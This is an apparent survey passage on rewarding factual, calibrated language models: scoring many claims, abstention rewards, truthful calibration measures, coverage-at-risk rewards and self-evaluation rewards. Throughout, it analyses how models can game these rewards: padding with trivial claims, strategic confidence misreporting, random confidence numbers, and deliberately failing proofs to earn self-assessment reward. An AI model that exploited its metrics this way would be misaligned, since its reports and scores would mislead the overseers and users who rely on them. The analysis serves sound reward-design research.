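
When an answer contains many claims, the designer has to combine their scores. Suppose a model can write either five claims that are each 95% likely to be right or twelve that are each 70% likely, and it states its confidence honestly. A claim with probability p of being right scores p² on average, which is about 0.90 per claim in the short answer and 0.49 in the long one.

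Averaging the scores of an answer's claims favors short answers, because adding a claim raises the average only if the new claim scores above it. The highest-scoring answer is a single claim, the surest one the model can find.

Adding the scores favors the long answer, 5.9 to 4.5, even though about 3.6 of its twelve claims will be false. Any extra claim with a confidence p above zero raises the expected total, because it adds p² on average. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday could list all 365 dates with a confidence of 1/365 each, and its total would be slightly above zero.

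The exam penalty from the previous section gives a designer control over this, with a charge of t/(1 − t) for each wrong claim and nothing for a claim left out. The expected reward for making a claim is

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. The model no longer has to write a number, because making a claim amounts to stating that its chance of being right is above t.

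| Way of scoring | Five claims at 95% | Twelve claims at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of p² | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Sum of p² | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Sum, wrong claim costs 1 (t = 0.5) | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Sum, wrong claim costs 3 (t = 0.75) | 4.0 | −2.4 |

At t = 0.5 every claim in both answers is worth making, and at t = 0.75 only the more certain ones are. But the penalty doesn't discourage trivial claims, because a claim that is certain to be true still earns a full point. The penalty also strengthens the incentive to be vague. At t = 0.75, "1954" earns 0.6 and "in the twentieth century" earns 0.96, a gap about twice as wide as under RLCR.

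### What factuality measures reward

Researchers usually score long answers with an automatic measure such as FActScore. A language model splits the text into small claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. This share is the answer's factual precision. Because it is an average, a model can raise it by leaving out the claims least likely to be supported.

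Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that FActScore is easy to exploit. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct to write biographies that either list obvious facts, such as that a footballer plays in a league, or repeat one safe fact in different words. The model's normal biographies scored 54.0%, the trivial ones 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% after learning to write trivial biographies.

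Their remedy filters the claims before checking them. When one claim follows from another, the filter keeps only one of the two. It also weights each claim by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only trivial facts, such as that the subject is a person, and drops claims with no weight. With the filter, normal biographies scored 49.6%, trivial ones 36.2% and repetitive ones 21.9%, and GPT-2's trivial biographies fell below 1%. However, the filter also lowered the score of normal answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%.

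A designer can test any measure for this weakness before training on it. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes one way to do this for summaries, which is to append phrases with no factual content and see whether the score changes.

VeriScore, a later measure, also accounts for how much information a text contains. Let S be the number of supported claims, A the number of all claims, and K the number of correct claims a good answer should contain. Precision is S/A and recall is S/K, capped at 1. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals 2S/(A + K) when S is below K. If K is 10, the five sure claims score about 0.63 and the twelve riskier ones about 0.76. If K is 5, the shorter answer scores higher, 0.95 to 0.82.

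F1 also rewards a good deal of guessing. Until the answer has K correct claims, adding a claim raises the expected score roughly whenever its chance of being right is more than half of the current score. A model with a score of 0.63 can therefore raise its expected score by adding a claim to which it assigns only a 32% chance of being true. The choice of K matters a lot too. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call it semi-arbitrary, since K is the median number of claims the measure counts per answer in a dataset. They report the number of supported claims instead.

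### What happened in training on factuality

Chen and colleagues used a faster version of VeriScore as a reward for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In early experiments, one model gave an answer that had high precision but was nearly useless. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it said that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

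Their final reward can combine precision with two bonuses. One grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims. The other is for relevance, and the model earns it when a judge prefers its answer to the original model's. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
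|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small detail bonus | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large detail bonus | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows show why measuring factuality alone is not enough. Adding the detail bonus improved both precision and the number of correct claims, yet the answers got worse because the model added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding relevance corrected this and lowered precision by less than two points.

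Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers in this experiment, although Chen and colleagues warn that it tends to. Their formula may explain why. It divides the number of supported claims by one more than the total, to avoid dividing by zero, so an answer with one correct claim scores only 0.5 and an answer with twenty correct claims scores 0.95, which gives the model an incentive to write more. Their supervised training had no such incentive. It used the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question as the target, and the number of supported claims fell by a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5.

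Refusal does far more damage when a question calls for a long answer. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on five sets of questions, using VeriScore's F1. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 65.6 to 30.2 after it was trained to abstain when it was likely to be wrong. A long answer usually mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, and refusing the whole question discards both. Reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward left Qwen3-8B almost unchanged at 65.2 but raised Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.0.

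Their own method leaves out only the unreliable parts of an answer. A fact-checker labeled each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrote the final answer to drop or soften whatever came from unreliable steps. Training on these examples taught the model to label its own reasoning as it went and to answer accordingly. After further training to imitate a stronger model, Qwen3-8B reached 70.6. Because the labels come from outside checks on reasoning already written, the model gains nothing by reasoning more cautiously.

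A designer can also specify what an answer must cover. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards the share of a factual checklist that the answer includes and the truthfulness of its claims. The checklist comes from correct facts that the original model could already express, so the reward doesn't push the model to guess at facts outside its knowledge. Trivial statements don't raise the checklist score, but they can still raise the truthfulness score.

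### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

For short questions, abstention matters more than length. Rewarding only correctness encourages guessing, and the simplest way to discourage it is to give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the penalty above with t = 0.5.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (*TruthRL*, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this reward. On CRAG, a set of factual questions given to the model with retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. When the researchers penalized abstentions as heavily as wrong answers, the model almost stopped abstaining and gave 60.3% right answers and 39.5% wrong ones.

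Any threshold loses some right answers, because a model can be correct to abstain from a question it would get right 30% of the time. To check whether the model refuses too often, a designer can compare it with one that always answers and calculate what share of the refused questions the second model gets right. With a penalty of 1, that share should be well below 50%.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, report figures that allow this comparison. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions and tested it on that dataset and three others. The table compares models trained with either the fixed reward of 1, 0 and −1 or their own method to a model trained only for correctness, which never abstained.

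| Question set | Fixed reward: abstentions | Of those, right if answered | KARL: abstentions | Of those, right if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.6% | 40% | 40.6% | 33% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 32.3% | 48% | 23.5% | 38% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 57.0% | 47% | 32.8% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | 18.1% | 58% | 9.1% | 26% |

On ARC-Challenge, the fixed reward made the model refuse questions it would have answered correctly more often than not, so it would have earned more reward by answering everything. On BioASQ, its share of correct answers fell from 55.8% before training to 39.0% after. These percentages are estimates, because the compared models were trained differently and may not know the same things.

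Gao and colleagues call this problem an abstention trap. Early in training, most GRPO groups that could teach the model anything about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining nearly always earned more reward. Once a model abstains every time, all rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. The fixed reward suits the model at the start of training, when it answers 38.7% of Natural Questions correctly and would lose points by always answering. Training for correctness raises its accuracy to 56.3%, but a model that has already stopped answering never reaches that accuracy.

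KARL's reward depends on the group of answers sampled for each question. If at least one is right, the question counts as solvable, and abstentions are penalized as much as wrong answers. If none is right, abstaining earns a reward of 1. In the first stage of training, KARL also uses a plain correctness reward on part of the data, which gives the model time to improve before it learns to abstain.

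This reward has two weaknesses that its results don't show. First, it sets no clear threshold for solvability. With eight samples, a question that the model gets right only 10% of the time counts as solvable 57% of the time, and the model then learns to guess. Second, the model's own samples determine what is solvable, so a model that abstains in every sample gets a reward of 1 each time, as much as one that is always right. GRPO doesn't lead directly to constant abstention, because it compares answers only within a group, and a single right answer makes every abstention in its group score poorly. An algorithm that compared rewards across questions could teach the model to always abstain.

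*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the abstention reward separately for each question, for agents that search before answering. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining 1 − p*, where p* reflects the model's estimated ability on that question. If p* is accurate, answering is better whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. A fixed reward of 0.5 gives the same threshold, but a smaller gap between the expected rewards for answering and abstaining. On a question with a 20% chance, answering earns 0.2 on average, while abstaining earns 0.8 instead of the fixed 0.5. The estimate should come from before training, since otherwise a model could earn more by becoming worse at questions it finds hard. The method also lowers the abstention reward, to as little as −1, when the model abstains too often in a batch, and raises it when the model abstains too rarely.

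The effect of a fixed abstention reward also depends on its size. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Every reward so far builds one level of caution into the model, but a guess that helps someone with a crossword could be dangerous in a question about an elevator's load limit. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which means stating the scoring rule in the question. For example, the question might include a rule that abstaining earns 75% of the credit, which is equivalent to deducting 3 points for an error.

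They tested the idea on four leading models from 2025 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. In the table, "plain" means without the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric: plain | With safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1: plain | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
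| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy for all four models but improved their scores when the question stated a penalty. Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. Under a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't. But the models adjusted too little, and at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

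An open rubric can also show whether a model's refusals are justified. With no rubric, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right. When the question said that errors carried no penalty, it abstained on 1.5% and got 21.8% right. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, so it had given up few correct answers by refusing. The older o4-mini, which rarely refused, was more accurate than GPT-5-mini without a rubric (20.6%) but less accurate with one (20.2%).

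Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. Their scoring also covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, not hedged or partial answers. They proposed open rubrics for evaluation, but a designer could also use them in training by drawing a different penalty for each question. The model would then have to use its estimate of its own accuracy, because no single habit of answering or refusing would score well at every penalty.

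### Paying for detail

None of these penalties stops a model from being vague, but forbidding vagueness would be wrong because a vaguer claim can preserve what the model does know. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites uncertain claims as more general ones, which made answers more factual and less specific on SimpleQA and Natural Questions. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) does the same for uncertain parts of longer texts, with a threshold that sets how much detail to give up for reliability. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which also adjusts the precision of each claim to the evidence, warns that such methods could make weak systems look trustworthy just because their answers are vague. It recommends reporting both how much detail remains and how much of the answer the evidence supports.

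A separate reward for informativeness makes the trade-off between detail and the risk of error explicit. Suppose a correct year earns 1, a correct century earns 0.5, and a wrong answer of either kind loses 1. If a model is 99% sure of the century, stating it has an expected reward of about 0.49. Giving the year is better only if the model is more than about 74% sure of it. The model that was 90% sure of 1954 would now give the year, while one that was 60% sure would give the century. A designer has to set the value of each level of detail, and the weights in *Core* are one way to estimate it.

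| What the designer fixes | What this prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A set list of questions | Picking easier questions | Vague answers, if the grader accepts them |
| Required coverage | Short answers and omissions | Padding, and guesses at required facts the model doesn't know |
| A reference answer that sets the level of detail | Vague answers | Rejection of right answers in other words |
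| A stated penalty | Blind guessing, and refusal when errors are cheap | Vague, trivial and repeated claims |
| A separate reward for informativeness | Vague and trivial claims | Detail that doesn't answer the question |

When questions are short and factual, a designer can fix the list of them, supply reference answers and state a penalty for errors, which leaves the model little to choose except whether to answer. Long answers have no single reference, so the best combination is probably a checklist of required facts, a penalty for errors and a judge of relevance. The designer should also count right claims, wrong claims and refusals separately and compare each count with the original model's, because a ratio such as precision can improve while the answers get worse.

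## Scoring confidence so that constant or hedged numbers do not win

After deciding what a model must answer, a designer still has to score its confidence numbers, and some scores favor numbers that carry no information. The best known of these is expected calibration error (ECE), the calibration error in the training results above. ECE is calculated by grouping answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of answers.

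Suppose three models each answer 60% of the questions correctly. The constant model assigns 60% confidence to every answer. The sorting model assigns 90% to half of its answers and 30% to the other half, which matches its accuracy on each half. The overconfident model separates its answers into the same two halves but assigns them 100% and 50%.

| Model | ECE | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
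|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (60%) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sorting (90% and 30%) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident (100% and 50%) | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.175 |

The constant and sorting models both have a perfect ECE, although a user can't tell from the constant model's numbers which answers to trust. The overconfident model has the worst ECE, even though its numbers separate good answers from bad ones.

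The Brier score ranks the three more sensibly because it is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, as Foster and Hart (2022) explain in *Calibeating*. Both parts are computed by grouping the answers by stated number. The calibration part is the average squared gap between that number and the share of right answers in the group. The refinement part is the average variance within the groups, which is a(1 − a) for a group with a share a of right answers. It measures discrimination, and is low when each group contains almost only right answers or almost only wrong ones. The constant model has one group, with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The sorting model's groups have variances of 0.09 and 0.21, which average 0.15.

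Calibration is the easier part to fix. If a developer replaces the overconfident model's 100% with 90% and its 50% with 30%, its Brier score falls to 0.15. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can make this correction as it goes, by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecast was the same. In the long run this removes the whole calibration part, whatever the sequence of events. Relabeling doesn't help the constant model, because all its answers are in one group.

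Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that the same split exists for every proper scoring rule. A forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every bounded proper rule. But they also construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose refinement compares differently under the Brier score and another proper rule, so a claim that one model discriminates better can depend on the rule used.

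### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the events. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that if the forecaster may draw each forecast at random, the stated probabilities can come arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on any sequence of events. Any forecasting rule without this randomness fails on some sequence. For example, if it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%, every low forecast is followed by rain and every high one by a dry day.

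*Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) uses the minimax theorem for two-player games to prove that a single random forecasting strategy works against every rainmaker. The theorem gives this result because a forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy, even a random one, could announce the resulting probability of rain each day. The proof also shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

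A language model usually answers separate questions from one broad distribution, and training feedback can teach it its overall accuracy on them. If it reported that accuracy as its confidence in every answer, it would maximize a reward based on ECE alone.

### Misreporting that lowers the measured error

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by stating them. ECE fails this test on finite samples. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which each answer has a slightly different chance of being right, between one third and two thirds. An honest model states a different number for each answer, so grouping answers by exact number puts only one in each group. Since each answer is either right or wrong, the gap between stated confidence and outcome is always at least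 one third. A model that always states 50% has an error close to zero, and so does one that always states 51%, even though it is miscalibrated.

Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, point out that with m bins the honest forecaster's sampling error is about √m times the constant forecaster's, or roughly three times for ten bins. Hartline and colleagues prove a stronger result about ECE and the other calibration measures in use before theirs. For any stated numbers and outcomes, replacing every number with the average of all the stated numbers never raises the measured error, because overestimates and underestimates can then cancel.

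Feedback between answers creates another opening for gaming. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple construction, restated here for a language model. Questions come in groups of three, and the model learns the result after each answer. It has an even chance of getting the first question right, is certain to get the second wrong, and is certain to get the third right.

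In each group of three questions, an honest model states 50% on the answer it is unsure of, 0% on the one it knows to be wrong and 100% on the one it knows to be right. Over 300 questions, about 50 of its 100 uncertain answers will be right, but the count is typically off by about four, which gives an ECE of about 0.013. A strategic model also starts each group by stating 50% on the uncertain answer. If that answer was right, it states 50% on the answer it knows to be wrong, and otherwise it states 50% on the answer it knows to be right. Each group then has exactly one right and one wrong answer at 50%, so the ECE is zero. The strategic model's Brier score is worse, at 0.167 compared with 0.083 for the honest model.

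The incentive exists even without such a regular pattern. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any independent events with probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, some strategy achieves a far lower smooth calibration error (a variant of ECE without bins) than honest forecasting.

### Which measures are truthful

Proper scoring rules are truthful by definition, but they don't measure calibration, because even an honest 50% forecast of a fair coin flip gets a Brier penalty of 0.25. A calibration measure should approach zero for calibrated forecasts and stay above zero for others. Hartline and colleagues found the first measure of this kind that is exactly truthful, for outcomes that are independent and revealed together.

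Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the forecasts at a random threshold. In each bin it sums the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the result. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages over all thresholds. The usual squared version of binned ECE also divides each bin's squared sum by the number of forecasts in the bin, which gives the forecaster a reason to manipulate which forecasts share a bin. Without that division, the expected error for n forecasts is a squared bias plus (1/n²) times the sum of p(1 − p) over all events, where p is an event's true probability. The forecasts affect only the bias, which is zero when they are honest.

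A language model can change p as well, because it chooses the answer whose correctness it forecasts. Lu and colleagues show that this breaks the guarantee. Suppose the model gives its best answer a 50% chance of being right, a second answer 40% and a third 10%. Over n questions like this, the error is 0.25/n if the model gives its best answer and honestly states 50%. If it gives the 10% answer and states 10%, the error is 0.09/n.

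Their correction adds the share of wrong answers, divided by n, to the error. The two errors become 0.75/n and 0.99/n, so the best answer again has the lower error. RLCR uses the same correction in training. For a calibrated model, n times the corrected error equals 1 minus the average RLCR reward.

| Measure | Assumption about outcomes | Proved result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged two-bin error (Hartline and colleagues) | Independent, revealed together | Exactly truthful |
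| Corrected confidence error (Lu and colleagues) | The same, and the forecaster picks the answer | Exactly truthful |
| Subsampled smooth calibration error (Haghtalab and colleagues) | Revealed one at a time, any dependence | Honest error within a constant factor of the best possible |
| Subsampled step calibration (Qiao and Zhao (2025), *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*) | Revealed one at a time, independent | Honest error within a constant factor of the best possible |
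| Smooth calibration error with a threshold and a small squared-error term (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*) | Revealed one at a time | Factor approaches 1 as the sequence grows |

The subsampled measures score a random half of the forecasts. A forecaster who doesn't know which past errors will count can't reliably balance them with later misreports. Qiao and Zhao wanted a measure that also limits the losses of people who act on the forecasts. They found that an earlier measure of this kind rewards forecasters who hedge by exaggerating their uncertainty. Their own measure avoids most of this, but they prove that no measure can be both truthful and fully protective of users for arbitrary sequences. A little random noise in the true probabilities removes most of this conflict.

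Gokul and colleagues prove that exact truthfulness is impossible when outcomes arrive one at a time, even if they are independent. Their argument uses rare runs of bad luck. Suppose ten answers each have an even chance of being right and all turn out wrong, which happens once in 1,024 times, and the next ten are certain to be right. An honest model switches to 100% for those, so its record still shows ten wrong answers at 50%. A model that keeps stating 50% ends with ten right and ten wrong answers at that confidence, which looks perfectly calibrated. The gain from such misreporting can be made exponentially small in the length of the sequence, so it hardly matters in practice.

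All these results assume a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Language models are usually tested on a fixed set of unrelated questions and scored at the end. This fits the independence assumption, so the exactly truthful measures can be used.

Lu and colleagues also show a practical benefit, using image classifiers. They measured the rank correlation between classification error and calibration error across checkpoints of one small classifier. With the usual ECE, the correlation was 0.97 with 2,000 bins and −0.28 with five, so the number of bins determined whether more accurate checkpoints looked better or worse calibrated. With a truthful error computed class by class, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.88. With the corrected confidence error they were 1.00 and 0.27, so that measure is still sensitive to the number of bins. The theory behind these rankings covers models that are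 already close to calibrated, and Lu and colleagues warn that language models often aren't after fine-tuning.

### Coverage at a chosen risk

Honestly reported confidence may still be too coarse to be useful. Many users want to accept the model's most confident answers and send the rest to a human expert. Coverage at risk measures how well this works. Coverage at 5% risk, written C@5, is the largest share of answers a user can accept by setting a confidence threshold while keeping the error rate among the accepted answers at or below 5%.

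The sorting model has a C@5 of zero because one in ten of its answers at 90% confidence is wrong. If it learned to divide that half of its answers into two equal groups, one right 99% of the time and the other 81%, C@5 would rise to 25%, but the Brier score would improve only from 0.150 to 0.146. The Brier score therefore rewards fine distinctions among confident answers only slightly.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) designed a reward called CARE for this purpose in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that existing rewards score each answer alone, pushing confidence toward 1 if the answer is right and toward 0 if it is wrong, and that confidence scores at these extremes give no information about how answers compare.

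This describes the push from a single sample, but averaged over many samples, the Brier reward is still highest at the true probability. Their histograms suggest that the coarseness of the confidence numbers was the bigger problem. The RLCR model they tested mostly used single-decimal numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, and almost never very low ones. Answers with the same number must be accepted or rejected together, so a user of such a model has only a few thresholds to choose from.

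CARE computes its reward from a set of answers:

1. Sample 32 answers to each of 12 questions, each with a stated confidence, and pool all 384.
2. Sort them by confidence. For each of seven risk levels from 0 to 25%, find the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping errors within that level.
3. Reward right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and penalize the opposite placements. The size of the reward is the squared distance from the threshold.

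With a threshold of 0.5, a right answer given with confidence 0.7 earns 0.04, and a right answer given with confidence 0.3 loses 0.04. The full reward also includes terms for correctness, format, the Brier score and how spread out the confidence numbers are.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained Qwen2.5-7B on either mathematics or HotpotQA and compared CARE with RLCR. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. They computed expected calibration error (ECE) after fitting a simple correction to each model's confidence scores on separate training questions.

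| Training data | Test data | C@5: RLCR | C@5: CARE | Ranking: RLCR | Ranking: CARE | ECE: RLCR | ECE: CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Math | 0.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 83.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Math | Other subjects | 4.9% | 15.9% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 25.7% | 22.1% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% | 78.8% | 80.7% | 1.9% | 8.0% |
| HotpotQA | Other datasets | 12.3% | 23.6% | 67.7% | 71.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% |

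Accuracy was about the same or better with CARE, except in the transfer from math to other subjects, where it fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. The jump from 0.8% to 42.4% is partly because the RLCR model's confidence scores allowed few thresholds. On the math set Big-Math-Digits, RLCR's coverage was 0.1% at a risk of 15% but 68.3% at a risk of 20%, where CARE reached 85.0%. The better ranking on math shows that CARE also improved discrimination. Results were more mixed with a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B. C@5 on math rose only from 0 to 0.7%, and in the transfer from HotpotQA it fell from 7.8% to 5.0%.

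CARE's higher ECE on its own kind of question is unsurprising because the coverage reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model is 70% sure and the threshold is 0.5. Stating 0.7 earns 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016 on average, and stating 1 earns 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. With a fixed threshold, the coverage reward alone pushes confidence toward 1 for every answer that is more likely right than wrong, which CARE was supposed to avoid. The Brier term counteracts this. If both terms have equal weight and all the thresholds are at 0.5, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.83 rather than 0.7.

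### A bonus for spread-out numbers

CARE also rewards the model for using many different numbers. One term divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 bins and favors numbers in bins that contain few other answers from the set. The other penalizes a number in proportion to the share of answers whose numbers are within one percentage point of it.

Neither bonus depends on whether the answers are right, so a model can raise both by writing random numbers. A model that always states 60%, its true accuracy, gets the minimum of −1 on both bonuses, while one that draws a number at random each time gets about 0.94 for uniqueness and slightly less than zero for spread. The random numbers also raise the Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.33, but the penalty and the bonuses each have a weight of 0.1, and the coverage term can change the comparison by only a few hundredths. The random model therefore earns over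 0.2 more per answer, when a right answer is worth 0.5. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, this reward trains it to state random numbers instead of its true accuracy.

A model that has some knowledge gains from using it. If it must spread its numbers anyway, the Brier and coverage terms pay it to put the high ones on the answers most likely to be right. The ablations, in which Rodriguez and Rohrbach removed one term at a time from the math training, fit this account:

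| Reward | C@5 on math | Average error along the coverage curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.8% | 19.3% |
| Full CARE | 42.4% | 12.5% |
| Without the coverage term | 16.3% | 19.3% |
| Without the uniqueness bonus | 30.2% | 13.2% |
| Without the bonus for spread across bins | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| Without the Brier term | 40.3% | 12.1% |

Without the coverage term, the bonuses raised C@5 from 0.8% to 16.3% but left the average error the same as with RLCR. They gave users more thresholds to choose from without improving the overall ordering of the answers.

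A developer can check for noise by sampling the model's confidence in the same answer to the same question several times. If these scores vary about as much as the scores for different answers, the variation between answers carries little information.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach also warn that raising the coverage weight carelessly can teach the model to give terrible answers with confidence 0. This can happen because, in their formula with a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer at confidence 0 earns 0.81 from the coverage term, while a right answer at confidence 1 earns only 0.01. The correctness reward has to outweigh that difference, as it does at the weights they chose.

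### What to train on and what to report

The safest training reward is still a proper score for each answer combined with enough reward for correctness, as in RLCR or one of the other rewards that Tan and colleagues place between overconfidence and underconfidence. ECE alone is a poor training target. If users will accept only the most confident answers, a coverage term is worth adding at a small weight. The developer can correct the confidence numbers afterward with a function that keeps their order, which leaves coverage unchanged. The bonus for spread-out numbers should also stay small, and it is worth keeping only if ranking improves on held-out questions.

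Developers should report the Brier score with its two parts and with accuracy, because a model that always states its own accuracy, a, already scores a(1 − a). On HotpotQA, RLCR and CARE both had a Brier score of 0.098, with accuracies of 86.1% and 87.6%, so constant forecasts would have scored 0.120 and 0.109. RLCR improved more on its constant forecast, but CARE's C@5 was more than twice as high because CARE ranked its most confident answers better. Developers should therefore also report coverage at the risk users will accept and the number of distinct confidence values the model uses. If they include ECE, they should also give the number of bins and the ECE of a constant forecast on the same questions.

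## Rewarding a model for judging or reporting on its own work

A model can report on its own work by stating its confidence in an answer, critiquing its own proof, deciding whether a first attempt needs correcting, or listing the instructions it failed to follow. Because the model does the work before reporting on it, a reward for accurate reports can also change the work. In particular, the model may learn to make mistakes on purpose, since those are the easiest to report accurately. The size of this risk depends on whether an outside grader checks the report or the model's own grade becomes the reward.

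### A proof and the model's critique of it

As a formula, the reward that Shao and colleagues used to train DeepSeekMath-V2, their proof-writing model, is

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m.

Here s is a verifier's score for the proof (0, 0.5 or 1), s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its written critique, from 0 to 1. A model assigns m through meta-verification, checking whether the flaws listed in the critique exist and justify the score. Shao and colleagues added this step because a verifier could otherwise earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. In the verifier's own training, meta-verification raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96.

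The table gives the reward for several outcomes.

| Proof | Score the model gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50, depending on the critique |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

Once a model has written a proof, it receives a higher reward for assessing it honestly. A bad proof receives 0.24 if the model rates it as bad and nothing if the model rates it as good. But the model also receives 0.24 if it deliberately writes a hopeless proof and rates it as bad, much as it can get a perfect Brier score by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

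Whether deliberate failure pays depends on how well the model spots its own errors. Suppose a serious attempt is correct with probability p and otherwise worthless. The model never doubts a correct proof, and it recognizes and correctly explains a share d of its failures. Its expected reward is p + 0.24(1 − p)d, which exceeds 0.24 when

p > 0.24(1 − d)/(1 − 0.24d).

A model that never detects its own failures would get more reward by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below 24%, which is the weight on the self-evaluation. If it detects half of its failures, the threshold drops to about 14%, and if it detects all of them, failing on purpose never increases its reward. If the self-evaluation had half the weight, the threshold for a model that detects none of its failures would rise to 50%.

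Olympiad problems can easily fall below these thresholds, but two features of the training help counter the trap. A proof with only minor errors receives a reward of at least 0.38 even if the model overrates it, so a serious attempt often gets some reward. Shao and colleagues also started each round of proof training from the weights of the verifier they had just trained, so the model could already find flaws before there was any incentive to fake them.

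The results show no sign of deliberate failure. Human experts judged that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and on problems it did not solve, it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs. On another set of problems, the researchers ran 32 attempts per problem and picked the one the model rated highest. The chosen proofs scored well above the average attempt. The researchers did not compare this reward with one for proof quality alone, so it is unclear how much the self-evaluation term helped.

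The proof writer learns to match the verifier's judgments, which can be wrong. If the verifier accepts a flawed proof and the writer also rates it correct, the writer earns the full reward of 1. The verifier's weights stay fixed while the writer trains, so the writer cannot make the verifier more lenient. However, the two start from the same weights, so the writer may miss the same errors as the verifier.

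This supports weighting the work far more heavily than the self-evaluation, checking the model's reasons as well as the score it gives itself, and teaching it to find errors before rewarding it for admitting them.

### Rewards for improving on a first attempt

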